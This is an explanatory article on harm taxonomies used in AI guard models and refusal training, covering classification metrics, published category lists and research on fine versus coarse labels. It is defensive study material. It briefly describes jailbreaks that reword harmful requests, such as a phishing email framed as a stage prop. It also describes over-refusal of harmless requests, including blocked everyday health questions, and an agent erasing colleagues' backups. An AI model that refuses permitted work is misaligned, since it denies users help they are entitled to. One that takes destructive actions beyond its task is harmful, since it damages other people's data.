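# Fine-grained harm taxonomies in safety classifiers and refusal training

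## Guard models, refusal training and what counts as a new kind of harm

A harm taxonomy is a list or tree of categories, such as violent crime, self-harm, hate and privacy, that AI developers use to sort harmful content. Some categories have narrower subcategories, such as phishing within fraud. Developers use these taxonomies to build guard models and to do refusal training. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. Refusal training teaches the assistant model itself to decline harmful requests.

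Guard models' lists of harm categories have grown longer. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023 as one of the first guard models built on a large language model, started with six categories and later expanded to fourteen. *SingGuard* (2026), a guard model for text and images from Ant Group, has more than 80 fine-grained risk types. Longer lists take more work to write and to label data with, and it isn't obvious how much they help, because people also ask for harmful things that nobody thought to list.

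### One request through a deployed system

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from the zoo. In a system with a full set of safeguards, that exchange passes through three models.

The input guard runs first. It is also a language model, so the application puts the user's question into a template with an instruction, a list of unsafe categories and a required output format. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies that the first line of Llama Guard 4's output must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, such as "S1,S2" for violent and non-violent crimes. Asking how to buy a tiger is harmless, so the correct output here is only "safe".

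The question then reaches the assistant, which produces ordinary text. Classic refusal training teaches it either to comply in full or to decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI loosened this for GPT-5. The training method scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward. An unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, while a general overview or a refusal that offers alternatives can still get a good one. OpenAI still uses the idea of a refusal boundary. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained that model to draw the boundary more conservatively for users flagged as potentially high risk.

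The output guard runs last. Its template contains the reply and, for context, the question, but the guard is instructed to judge only the reply. It should label the zoo suggestion "unsafe" and give the code for criminal planning in the original list, or for non-violent crimes in the newer one. Developers usually sort requests and replies by the same categories. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of such supervision systems, uses the same eleven categories for both.

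Some tools also judge whether the assistant refused. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that judging whether a reply is harmful doesn't show whether it is a refusal. If someone asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) and the assistant declines to help with violence, the reply is safe but useless. Refusing or flagging a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one, is called over-refusal.

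What happens after an "unsafe" verdict depends on the application. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library has the simplest arrangement. Whether a message passes depends only on the word "unsafe", and the library stores the category codes as extra information, according to its documentation page *Llama Guard*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that sends flagged biology requests to a model less capable than Claude Fable 5 instead of blocking them outright. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content in a sensitive domain and a slower reasoning model to review it, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

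### The coarse decision and the fine label

A Llama Guard verdict thus consists of a coarse decision, safe or unsafe, and a fine label that names the kind of harm. *GLiGuard* (2026) treats these as separate tasks, a binary safety verdict and a classification into fourteen harm types for routing and audit logs. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) argue that the label is also useful because a product usually has to tell the user why it blocked a request.

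Llama Guard's score for a message is the probability that the first word of its output is "unsafe", and the operator picks the threshold above which the system acts. The model generates category codes only after that word, so in this format the codes can't inform the verdict on the same message. Learning to predict them could improve the verdict only during training, by changing the weights that produce both.

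The usual metrics concern the coarse decision. Suppose a guard model screens 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags, here 80/100 = 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, 80/125 = 0.64. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the guard flags, 45/900 = 0.05.

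Precision and F1 are easy to misread because they depend on how common harm is in the test set. If 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, a guard with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has a precision below 2%. A guard that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67 on a test where half the items are harmful, even though it doesn't separate harmful items from harmless ones.

Misses and false alarms also have different consequences. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, rank guards by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable for dangerous content, but false alarms affect legitimate users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and expected these users to find it frustrating. Small labeling choices can change recall and precision a lot. The guard model in *Qwen3Guard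 Technical Report* (2025) has a third verdict, "Controversial", and Harsh and colleagues found that counting it as unsafe raised recall from 47% to 84% but lowered precision from 89% to 69%.

None of these metrics checks the fine label. If a guard flags a phishing email and files it under privacy, the email still counts as a correct flag. Inan and colleagues make this explicit for tools that give a separate probability for each category. They take the highest one as the overall score,

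score = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ),

and ignore whether the winning category is the right one. This matters for harms outside the taxonomy. A guard has no correct category for such a message, but it can still reach the correct coarse decision through a wrong one.

### Three routes from a taxonomy into a model

"Training with a finer taxonomy" can mean several things, and they needn't have the same effect.

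The most direct way to use a harm taxonomy is to make its categories the classifier's output labels. Inan and colleagues had a red team (specialists who probe AI systems for failures) label 13,997 prompt–response pairs by safety and by category, then trained Llama Guard to write the category code after "unsafe". Training therefore penalizes the model for confusing two kinds of harm, even when it correctly labels the pair unsafe.

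Categories can also guide data collection. Rao and colleagues generated harmful prompts for 13 harm subcategories so that each would have examples. They added harmless prompts that look dangerous and harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Such examples, which share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones, are called hard negatives. As Ghosh and colleagues note, the resulting training set has only safe/unsafe labels. The subcategories determined what a model trained on this set learns from, but the model never has to name them. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, the company similarly gathered more human and synthetic data when it added categories.

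The remaining route is for developers to put policy text, meaning written category definitions, in the guard model's prompt. According to OpenAI, a traditional classifier is never shown the safety policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as an input alongside the content. Developers can then change the rules by editing a document instead of retraining the model. This approach uses more computation per message, and OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

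A model may not use a policy placed in its prompt, so developers also train it to do so. Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the prompts of some harmful training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". *SingGuard* goes further, with training examples in which the same content gets different verdicts as the rules gain exemptions or widen in scope. It also uses fine categories to plan synthetic data and rewards the model for naming the right one. If a guard like that improves after its developers refine the taxonomy, the improvement alone doesn't reveal whether it came from the prompt, the synthetic data or the reward.

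Refusal training uses the same routes in a slightly different form. In the method of Yuan and colleagues, every safety-related training prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has its own written specification. A model generates example reasoning and answers with the specification in its prompt. The developers then remove the specification and train the assistant to produce the same reasoning and answers without it, so the assistant doesn't need the policy text when it responds to users.

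### Four kinds of novelty

A claim that a safeguard "generalises to new harms" can refer to at least four different situations.

The mildest form of novelty is new wording for a listed harm. For example, someone who wants a phishing email might ask for it as a prop in a stage play about office workers. The correct verdict is the same as for a plain request. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safeguards, often work this way, and Rao and colleagues built their adversarial examples by rewriting plain requests with tactics mined from real conversations. Wording can affect the response even without trickery. Yuan and colleagues show a refusal-trained model answering a technical question in one phrasing and declining it in another that asks for the same information.

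A new kind of harm can also be an unlisted subcategory of a listed category. Meta defines non-violent crimes as including, but "not limited to", financial, property, drug, weapons and cyber crimes. Smuggling a protected parrot through customs isn't on that list but plainly belongs in the category, and a guard model that uses the general definition well has some basis for flagging it.

A guard model has less to go on when a harm falls outside its listed categories. For example, a user might tell an agent, an AI system that can operate a computer, to free up space on a shared drive, and the agent might start erasing colleagues' only backups. None of Meta's fourteen categories fits this well. *BraveGuard* (2026), which trains guards for computer-use agents, includes such destructive operations among its risks and argues that guards trained on fixed taxonomies become brittle as new tools and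 capabilities appear. One remedy is to keep looking for missing categories. Ghosh and colleagues let annotators choose "Other" and describe the hazard in their own words, then turned those descriptions into nine new fine-grained categories.

Whether a harm counts as an unlisted subcategory or an unlisted category depends on the taxonomy. A broad heading like "criminal planning" covers many harms that a narrower taxonomy would leave out. "Unseen" is also relative. An unseen category has no examples in the safety training data under study, but a guard model is built from a general language model, whose earlier training probably included descriptions of most human wrongdoing.

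A policy change is a different kind of novelty, because the content itself can be familiar. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards often diverted everyday health questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses, generated new training data from them and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related diversions by about 85%. The correct verdict on the same questions had changed. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) generalise the point for images, arguing that acceptability depends on both the content and the policy in force. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) argues for guards that accept custom categories mainly because products differ in what they allow.

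Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others, because they require different behaviour. A guard should keep its verdict when a request is reworded, but change its verdict on the same text when the policy changes. Song and colleagues tested the response to a changed policy by showing models the same image under one policy that allows it and another that blocks it. Many models with a respectable F1 almost never got both right. A guard may catch the parrot smuggler only because its definition of non-violent crime is broad enough to cover the case, which would not help it catch the erased backups.

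Catching unlisted harms can conflict with following a changed policy. A guard that recognizes harms beyond its listed categories might catch the erased backups, but it could also keep blocking content that the operator has decided to allow. A guard that strictly follows its written policy would allow that content but could miss the erased backups. *SingGuard* bases its answer on the active rules, so a risk those rules don't cover may correctly count as safe. Inan and colleagues train for this behavior with examples in which they deleted the violated category. Letting an unlisted harm through is a failure if the operator didn't think of it, but not if the operator left it out on purpose, and the guard cannot distinguish the two cases.

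Ordinary benchmarks mostly miss this. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that developers typically train and test a guard under one fixed definition of harm, and Meta acknowledges in its model card that any guard should do better on a test whose policy matches its own. High scores on such tests mainly show how well a guard detects the harms its policy already lists.

Refining a taxonomy helps in a fairly trivial way, because a harm such as wildlife smuggling is no longer new once someone has added it to the list and collected examples of it. It is harder to determine whether a model trained on the longer list also gets better at handling unlisted subcategories, unlisted categories and changed policies.

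## How published taxonomies divide harmful requests

Published harm taxonomies range from a handful of categories to more than a thousand rules. Their lengths are hard to compare because developers built them for different purposes. OpenAI's free moderation service returns a separate score for each of 13 labels. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines 12 hazards on which MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, grades chatbots. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests guard models against real rules, with categories drawn from more than 150 policy documents, including platform guidelines, bar association guidance and the EU AI Act. SORRY-Bench, which tests refusals, has 450 unsafe instructions in 45 classes, according to *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025). That paper's own benchmark, BELLS, has 11 categories.

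| Taxonomy | Year | Levels and categories | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, original list (now history) | 2023 | One level: 6 categories | Output labels and policy text |
| WildGuardMix | 2024 | 13 subcategories | Plan for collecting prompts; training labels are only safe/unsafe |
| SORRY-Bench | 2024 | 45 classes | Testing refusals |
| OpenAI moderation | 2024, still current | Two levels: 6 categories, 7 subcategories | Output labels |
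| AILuminate v1.0 | 2025, still current | Two levels: 3 groups, 12 hazards | Grading chatbots |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | One level: 14 categories | Output labels and policy text |
| Aegis 2.0 | 2025 | 12 core categories, 9 finer ones and "Other" | Human labels for training data |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | One level: 10 categories | Output labels |
| BELLS | 2025 | One level: 11 categories | Testing guard models |
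| Poly-Guard | 2025 | Two levels: over 400 categories, over 1,000 rules | Testing guard models |

The figure for Qwen3Guard is Harsh and colleagues' count. Two of the older lists are still in use. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) has the same 13 labels as the live service, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* gives 12 hazard categories for the whole AILuminate family. The guard model HaloGuard has a finer taxonomy than Poly-Guard, with 2,940 subcategories.

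Taxonomies use a second level for different purposes. AILuminate sorts its hazards into three broader groups, which are physical, nonphysical and contextual. The contextual group contains sexual content and specialized advice, which a developer can switch off where they pose no problem. OpenAI's subcategories identify more serious or more specific forms of its main categories, such as "hate/threatening" under "hate".

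Aegis 2.0 has nine finer categories that sit beside its twelve core categories rather than subdividing them. Despite the name, some are broader than core categories. For example, the finer category "Illegal Activity" is broader than the core category "Criminal Planning/Confessions".

Kang and colleagues had GPT-4o extract individual rules from the policy documents, then cluster the rules into categories. One rule under child sexual exploitation, for instance, bans linking to abuse material even if it is fictional. They did this separately for eight domains, including finance, education and social media, because a privacy violation in a hiring process differs from one on Instagram. Some of the 400 categories therefore probably cover the same kind of harm in different domains.

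### Fraud and self-harm in different lists

Suppose a user asks for an email that impersonates a bank in order to collect passwords.

OpenAI's list has no fraud category. The nearest is "illicit", which covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts, with "how to shoplift" as the example. A guide to running a scam clearly fits, but a finished phishing email might not, because it contains no advice or instruction on committing fraud.

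AILuminate lists fraud and scams as examples of financial crime, which is part of its nonviolent crimes hazard. That hazard also includes theft, arson, drug production, illegal gun manufacture and hacking. Aegis 2.0 has a separate "Fraud/Deception" category. BELLS has one too, along with separate categories for economic harm and for malware and hacking. Poly-Guard classifies fraud by setting, with phishing under cybersecurity, fraud in general under finance, and fraudulent court filings under law.

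Guard models don't always do better on harms that have their own category. When Mariaccia and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 on their BELLS prompts, it flagged 86.7% of those about fraud, even though Meta's list only covers fraud under non-violent crimes. It flagged only 43.3% of those about privacy, which has its own category. The samples are small, because BELLS spreads 990 plain prompts over 11 categories and three levels of severity. That makes about 30 harmful prompts per category, so the comparison is roughly 26 hits against 13.

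For self-harm, by contrast, OpenAI makes the finest divisions. It has a general label, a label for people who say they are harming themselves or intend to, and a label for instructions and encouragement. AILuminate and Aegis 2.0 each have a single category. BELLS has none, so a request for suicide methods would presumably fall under physical harm.

The taxonomies differ partly because they classify different things. OpenAI's service also screens users' messages, and someone who describes their own plans needs a different response from someone who asks for a method. AILuminate's annotators judge only the chatbot's reply, so they don't need a label for the user's state of mind. AILuminate's definition focuses on replies that enable, encourage or endorse intentional self-harm, including disordered eating. It explicitly permits replies that encourage smoking or extreme sports, where injury isn't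 the aim.

Finer labels also seem harder to predict. OpenAI reports the area under the precision–recall curve for each label, a score from 0 to 1 that summarizes precision across all levels of recall. The general self-harm label scores 0.841, stated intent 0.826 and instructions 0.673. All seven subcategories score below their parent category. Some of that gap may exist only because subcategories have fewer positive examples. A classifier that guesses at random scores the share of positive examples, so rarer labels tend to score lower even if the classifier detects them equally well.

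### Merging twelve hazards into seven classes

Developers sometimes have to make a taxonomy coarser. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) aimed to build classifiers small enough to run without a graphics processor. They used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts from public datasets, then trained small models to reproduce its labels, a method called distillation. Public data was too sparse to support all 12 AILuminate hazards as separate classes, so the team merged the hazards into seven classes. The last column of the table gives the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 on 1,176 test prompts from AILuminate. This F1 counts a harmful prompt as correct only if the model assigns the right class, unlike the F1 of a safe/unsafe verdict.

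| Merged class | AILuminate hazards | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons | 0.775 |
| Sexual content | Sexual content, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation | 0.734 |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | 0.684 |
| Hate and defamation | Hate, defamation | 0.513 |
| Harmful advice | Specialized advice, plus other harm in the form of advice | 0.416 |
| Sensitive information | Privacy, intellectual property, plus confidential company information | 0.389 |
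| Illicit acts | Nonviolent crimes | 0.384 |

Cruz Filho and colleagues merged some hazards, including weapons and child sexual exploitation, because they had too few examples to train on alone. They merged others because they seemed to share features that a classifier could use. Hate and defamation both attack an identifiable target, for example, and privacy and intellectual property both involve information that shouldn't be shared. The second reason is more debatable, since a leaked home address and a pirated novel don't have much vocabulary in common, and the combined privacy and intellectual property class is one of the weakest.

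Merging hazards also loses information. To compare results with AILuminate, the researchers expand each class into all its original hazards, so a racist insult that the classifier correctly puts under "hate and defamation" also gets a defamation code. The researchers set aside 441 of the 6,802 test prompts because they had no matching class. Of these, 24 concerned elections, which the researchers had left out of scope, and 417 came from a source with incompatible categories.

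Self-harm was the scarcest class, with roughly 1,300 training examples, but the researchers didn't merge it with another class because it didn't combine well with any of them. DistilBERT, one of their small models, reached an F1 of 0.671 on self-harm and 0.323 on illicit acts, so a small category can be easier to learn than a larger one with a broad definition. Self-harm still needed the extra weight that the training procedure gave to rare classes. When the researchers removed that weighting from an even smaller model, its F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196.

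Llama Guard 3 and the generative student, the two models whose errors the researchers broke down by class, most often erred by calling a harmful prompt safe rather than by putting it in the wrong harm class. Defining the harm classes more sharply wouldn't directly fix those errors.

### Catch-all and overlapping categories

No list is complete, so taxonomies need a place for harms they don't name. Aegis 2.0 has an explicit catch-all, "Other", whose free-text descriptions became the nine finer categories. Ghosh and colleagues concede that these nine are sparse, and a few of them, such as "Immoral/Unethical", are practically catch-alls themselves. Annotators pick "Other" only after deciding that a text is unsafe, so it can reveal harms that lack a name but not harms that everyone has overlooked.

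Aegis 2.0 has a separate label, "Needs Caution", for texts that don't provide enough context to judge. It was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-annotated examples, or about 13%. Ghosh and colleagues counted them as safe in their experiments, though a more cautious developer could count them as unsafe. AILuminate annotators are instead instructed to assume benign intent and to flag truly borderline cases for further review.

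Other taxonomies have categories that act as catch-alls without being named as such. AILuminate's nonviolent crimes hazard ranges from psychological abuse to money laundering, and OpenAI's "illicit" category could include almost any crime. Categories this broad leave room for new kinds of crime, but their labels give little information about the specific request. That is a problem if the operator wants to route fraud and drug requests to different reviewers.

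Categories also overlap. Aegis 2.0 annotators labeled a question about how to ship a bomb without getting caught as both "Guns/Illegal Weapons" and "Criminal Planning/Confessions". The bank email from earlier could plausibly go under fraud, privacy, manipulation, criminal planning or illegal activity. Annotators are told to choose the smallest set of categories that fits, but two careful people could still choose different sets.

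Training data can unintentionally fail to show overlap between harm categories. Cruz Filho and colleagues designed their classifiers to assign several labels at once, but in the part of their data cleared for commercial use, Llama Guard 3 had assigned two classes to only 13 of 25,997 harmful prompts. The small models therefore had almost no examples of harms occurring together.

It also complicates comparisons between taxonomies. When Ghosh and colleagues tested their guard model on data with OpenAI's older labels, they had to decide which of their own categories would count as a match for each label. They accepted violence, criminal planning or weapons as a match for "violence", and profanity as a match for four of OpenAI's eight labels. They report category accuracy as high as 94%, but that figure depends on this lenient matching.

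### Thin categories and annotator agreement

Splitting categories also leaves fewer examples in each. Poly-Guard has more than 100,000 examples across 400 categories and 1,000 rules. That averages only about 250 per category and 100 per rule, including harmless examples, and real data is far less even. Ghosh and colleagues say they need more examples of threats and of sexual content involving minors. From a topic analysis of WildGuardMix, they conclude that child sexual abuse and self-harm are poorly represented there too. The most serious categories often have few examples, partly because such material is difficult to collect.

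Benchmark designers can avoid this by commissioning a set number of prompts for each category. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts per hazard in its public practice set and another 1,000 in its confidential official set. Benchmarks built from existing datasets have the same gaps as those datasets. Harsh and colleagues had only 173 examples of suicide and self-harm, all from one source. With so few examples, each one changes a model's recall in that category by more than half a percentage point.

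Less is known about how fine categories affect agreement between annotators. Twelve people annotated the Aegis 2.0 data, with at least three annotations per example, and Ghosh and colleagues report overall agreement of about 74%. They do not report agreement separately for the safe/unsafe decision, the core categories and the finer ones.

Simple percentage agreement can only stay level or fall as a tree of categories gets finer. Two annotators who both choose "phishing" have also agreed on its parent category, "fraud", and on "unsafe", but two who agree on "fraud" may disagree about which kind. How steeply agreement falls has to be measured, and can't be inferred from the 74% figure. Measures that correct for chance agreement may not follow this pattern, because random guesses match less often when there are more categories.

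Several projects avoid this problem by requiring agreement only on the coarse decision. AILuminate's annotators decide whether a reply is unacceptable under any hazard and don't have to say which one. Ghosh and colleagues used three language models to label chatbot responses for Aegis 2.0. They took a majority vote on safe or unsafe but kept every harm category that any of the three assigned. A fine label in that data can therefore come from a single model, while the coarse label needed at least two to agree. Cruz Filho and colleagues assigned classes to test prompts by mapping from other taxonomies, and they acknowledge that they never measured whether people would agree with those classes.

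### Comparing guard models across categories

Guard models with different taxonomies are hard to compare. Harsh and colleagues compared 14 models, including one with 4 categories, one with 23, and others that accept whatever categories the operator writes. To compare them on the same basis, the researchers adopted the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and defined eight safety subcategories within it, such as violence, threats and profanity.

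They then kept 79,331 of the 127,341 examples in four public datasets. They removed 31,921 for flirtation, which fit none of the eight subcategories. They also removed cybercrime, financial crime, privacy violations and disinformation, because under their reading of the framework these belong to security, privacy or accountability. Finally, they reduced every model's output to safe or unsafe. For example, they counted the "impolite" label from PoliteGuard, a politeness classifier, as unsafe. Such choices can decide the ranking. Qwen3Guard came first in recall, but it would have come tenth if the researchers had counted its "Controversial" verdict as safe.

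Average recall across the 14 models ranged from 78% on suicide and self-harm to 43% on threats. The gaps within a single model can be much larger. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the self-harm examples but only 12% of the profanity. Harsh and colleagues consider such models dangerously conservative. That judgment seems too severe for profanity, which isn't in Meta's list, so the low score partly reflects a difference between two policies. But the model also caught only 33% of hate speech, which Meta does list.

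Kang and colleagues found similar unevenness with a much finer taxonomy. They had language models with few safeguards write examples that break a given rule, and paired each with a harmless version written on the same topic. On these pairs, the F1 scores of 19 guard models typically had a standard deviation above 10 percentage points across categories. Under Instagram's rules, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

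The differences between domains are even larger. OpenAI's current moderation model had an F1 of 0.591 on cybersecurity and 0.003 on code generation. Granite Guardian, an IBM model with 3 billion parameters, reached 0.904 on finance but 0.638 on code. Kang and colleagues interpret the variation as a sign that developers have underrepresented some risks. As with profanity, some of it must also come from testing guard models on rules they were never meant to enforce. An average score is a poor guide to how a guard model will perform on a particular kind of harm, especially one outside its own taxonomy.

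### Adding categories after release

Developers revise taxonomies that are already in use. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports that its current moderation model, introduced in September 2024, added new harm categories to the existing service. The current list includes "illicit" and "illicit/violent" for advice on committing crimes, which none of the eight older labels that Ghosh and colleagues worked with covered. OpenAI gives precision–recall scores of 0.747 and 0.725 for these two labels, but has no earlier scores to compare them with because the labels are new.

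Anthropic compared results before and after its 2026 revision of Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards, but that revision changed the boundary of an existing category instead of adding a new one.

Llama Guard better shows what happens as a list of categories grows. Kang and colleagues tested four generations of it on 23 risk categories taken from Instagram's rules. Between the first version and Llama Guard 4, average F1 rose from 0.294 to 0.605, with misinformation rising from 0.045 to 0.692 and cybersecurity from 0.472 to 0.797. Hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third generation, then fell to 0.734.

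The longer list of categories may not explain the improvement, because Meta also changed the underlying language model and the training data between versions. The score for platform abuse rose from 0.151 to 0.440 even though none of Llama Guard 4's categories is about platform abuse, so something besides naming the harm must have raised that score.

Progress on one set of rules didn't carry over to others, either. Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.644 on examples based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 0.327 and Llama Guard 4 only 0.060, although Meta's current list of categories includes privacy.

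## When fine labels improve a coarse classification

Most research on whether fine labels improve coarse decisions uses photographs. To build a classifier that separates animals from vehicles, a developer can train it on those two labels, or train it to recognise cats, dogs, cars and trucks and then convert each answer to "animal" or "vehicle". The photographs are the same either way, so any difference in accuracy must come from the labels. Developers of guard models face a similar choice, with "unsafe" as the coarse class and fraud or weapons as fine classes within it. The analogy is imperfect, but controlled comparisons like this are much easier to set up with photographs than with harmful requests.

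### Adding probabilities or taking the top label

A classifier with several fine classes gives each one a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The natural way to get a coarse probability is to add up the fine classes that belong to it:

P(unsafe) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ,

where classes 1 to n are the harmful ones. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, use this rule.

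Suppose a guard model has learned three kinds of harm and receives a request for help with blackmail, which isn't one of them. It might produce these probabilities:

| Class | Probability |
|---|---|
| Safe | 0.40 |
| Weapons | 0.25 |
| Fraud | 0.20 |
| Hate | 0.15 |

The most probable single class is "safe", so a system that acts on the top label allows the request. But the three harmful classes have a combined probability of 0.60, so a system that sums them flags it, even though the type of harm is uncertain.

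With a threshold of 0.5, the two rules can disagree only when "safe" is the most probable class but the harmful classes add up to more. If a harmful class is the most probable, the harmful total is at least as large as the probability of "safe", so summing also gives "unsafe". Disagreement becomes easier as the list of harms grows, because "safe" can be the most probable class with slightly more than a quarter of the probability when there are three harmful classes, and slightly more than one fifteenth when there are fourteen. Unlisted harms are especially prone to this, since the model has no obvious category to concentrate its probability on.

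Summing can also produce false positives. If the model is unsure about a harmless message on an unfamiliar subject and spreads its probability evenly over fourteen harmful classes and "safe", the harmful classes would sum to 93%. Switching from the top label to the sum can therefore raise recall just by flagging more messages, harmful or not, so a fair comparison has to hold the false positive rate fixed.

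The sum also assumes that every message belongs to exactly one class. A tool that scores each category independently might give a phishing email 0.7 for fraud and 0.6 for privacy, which add up to 1.3.

Llama Guard's score is the probability of the word "unsafe", which covers every category code that could follow, so there is no need to choose between the rules.

The same split appears in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Pirovano and colleagues show that the usual loss for fine labels, cross-entropy, separates into two parts:

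fine loss = coarse loss + intra-class loss.

The intra-class loss penalises confusion between fine classes within the same coarse class. If the message in the table had been a weapons request, its fine loss would have been −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39. Of this, −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51 is the coarse loss, for giving "unsafe" a probability of only 60%, and −ln(0.25/0.60) ≈ 0.88 is the intra-class loss, for failing to single out weapons among the harms. Llama Guard's loss has the same two parts, and developers who add fine labels hope the intra-class part improves the coarse decision too.

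### How fine labels can help

Early evidence from deep learning suggested that fine labels can improve coarse classification. In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of image networks that differed only in whether their labels were fine or coarse, then converted each top fine label to its coarse class. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, training on ten fine classes instead of two coarse ones, animals and vehicles, raised coarse accuracy from 98.42% to 99.20%. On a set of fruit and vegetable photographs, accuracy rose from 89.65% to 93.15%. On three of the five datasets, a network trained on fine labels with less than 40% of the photographs was more accurate than one trained on coarse labels with all of them.

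On CIFAR-100, however, where the task was to sort photographs into 20 coarse classes, fine labels raised accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest the gain was small because learning to separate 20 classes already requires many features.

They explain the gains with an example about whiskers. If every cat in the training photographs has whiskers and no dog does, a network trained with coarse labels can get a perfect training score by detecting only whiskers. It then fails on a cat whose whiskers are out of view. A network that has to tell Persian from Siamese cats must also learn about ears, fur and tails, which can help it recognise that cat. Similarly, a guard model trained with coarse labels could learn to detect only openly malicious wording, and would then miss a politely worded request for a fake bank login page.

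*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves a formal version of this intuition. It models each input as a collection of patches, most of which are noise. Each of two coarse classes has a feature that its subclasses share, and each subclass also has its own feature. Easy examples contain both features, while hard examples lack the shared feature and contain distracting noise, so only the subclass feature can identify them.

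The proof follows how strongly the network responds to each feature during training. The network starts with random weights, so by chance a few neurons respond to each feature, and these initial responses are about equally strong. Suppose the coarse class has 20 subclasses. With coarse labels, the common feature appears in every training example of the class, but each subclass feature appears in only about one in 20. The response to the common feature therefore grows about 20 times as fast. Once it is strong enough to classify the training examples, the loss is close to zero and further training changes the network little. The responses to the subclass features stay too weak to outweigh the noise in a hard example.

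With fine labels, the network has to recognise each subclass separately. Within a subclass, the feature specific to it appears about as often as the feature shared by all subclasses, so the detectors for both grow at a similar rate.

The theorems imply that with coarse labels, the error rate on easy test examples approaches zero as the input dimension grows, but the error rate on hard ones stays above a fixed constant however long training continues (within a polynomial limit). With fine labels, both error rates approach zero. Hong and colleagues again use a top-label rule, which compares the highest score within each coarse class.

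These results depend on strong assumptions:

- The network has two layers and starts from random weights.
- The features are uncorrelated with each other.
- All training examples are easy ones.
- The labels contain no errors.
- Each coarse class has many subclasses, but not an extreme number.
- The test examples come from the same subclasses as the training examples.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that training only on easy examples exaggerates the effect. The last assumption matters most for new harms. The theorem covers unusual members of known subclasses, such as the polite phishing request, but not new subclasses. If a new subclass has the common feature, networks trained on either coarse or fine labels should recognise it. If it doesn't, its only useful feature is one neither network has seen, and learning other subclass features doesn't help because the model's features are uncorrelated.

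Hong and colleagues also tested how fine labels should be, using photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. They trained networks on labels of varying fineness, then trained them further to sort the photographs into 11 broad groups. The error fell as the number of fine classes rose to about 1,000, but increased beyond that. Labels based on biology worked best and random labels worst. Labels made by clustering photographs within each broad group worked better than those made by clustering without regard to the groups. So the fine labels have to be consistent and divide the data in a way that suits the coarse task.

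Errors in the fine labels can remove the benefit. Chen and colleagues assigned some CIFAR-10 photographs random fine labels within the correct coarse class. The gain of 0.78 points shrank to 0.13 with 3% of labels randomised, and with 10% the network did worse than one trained on coarse labels. Annotators' mistakes aren't random in this way, but they could also remove the benefit of fine labels in harm taxonomies such as Aegis 2.0, whose annotators often disagreed.

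### When fine labels hurt

Learning to tell cats from dogs doesn't help a classifier much with telling animals from vehicles, because features such as paws and wheels are enough to separate those two groups. Pirovano and colleagues use "boundary redundancy" to mean the degree to which telling fine classes apart requires distinctions that the coarse decision doesn't need. They expect fine labels to help most when redundancy is low.

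They tested this by regrouping the same four CIFAR-10 classes. In one task, the network had to separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks, so the boundary between cats and dogs was redundant. Networks trained on fine labels never beat those trained on coarse labels in this task. In another task, cats and trucks formed one coarse class and dogs and cars the other. The network had to tell cats from dogs to get the coarse answer right, and fine labels helped at every size of training set. On a task with intermediate redundancy, fine labels helped only when the training set was small.

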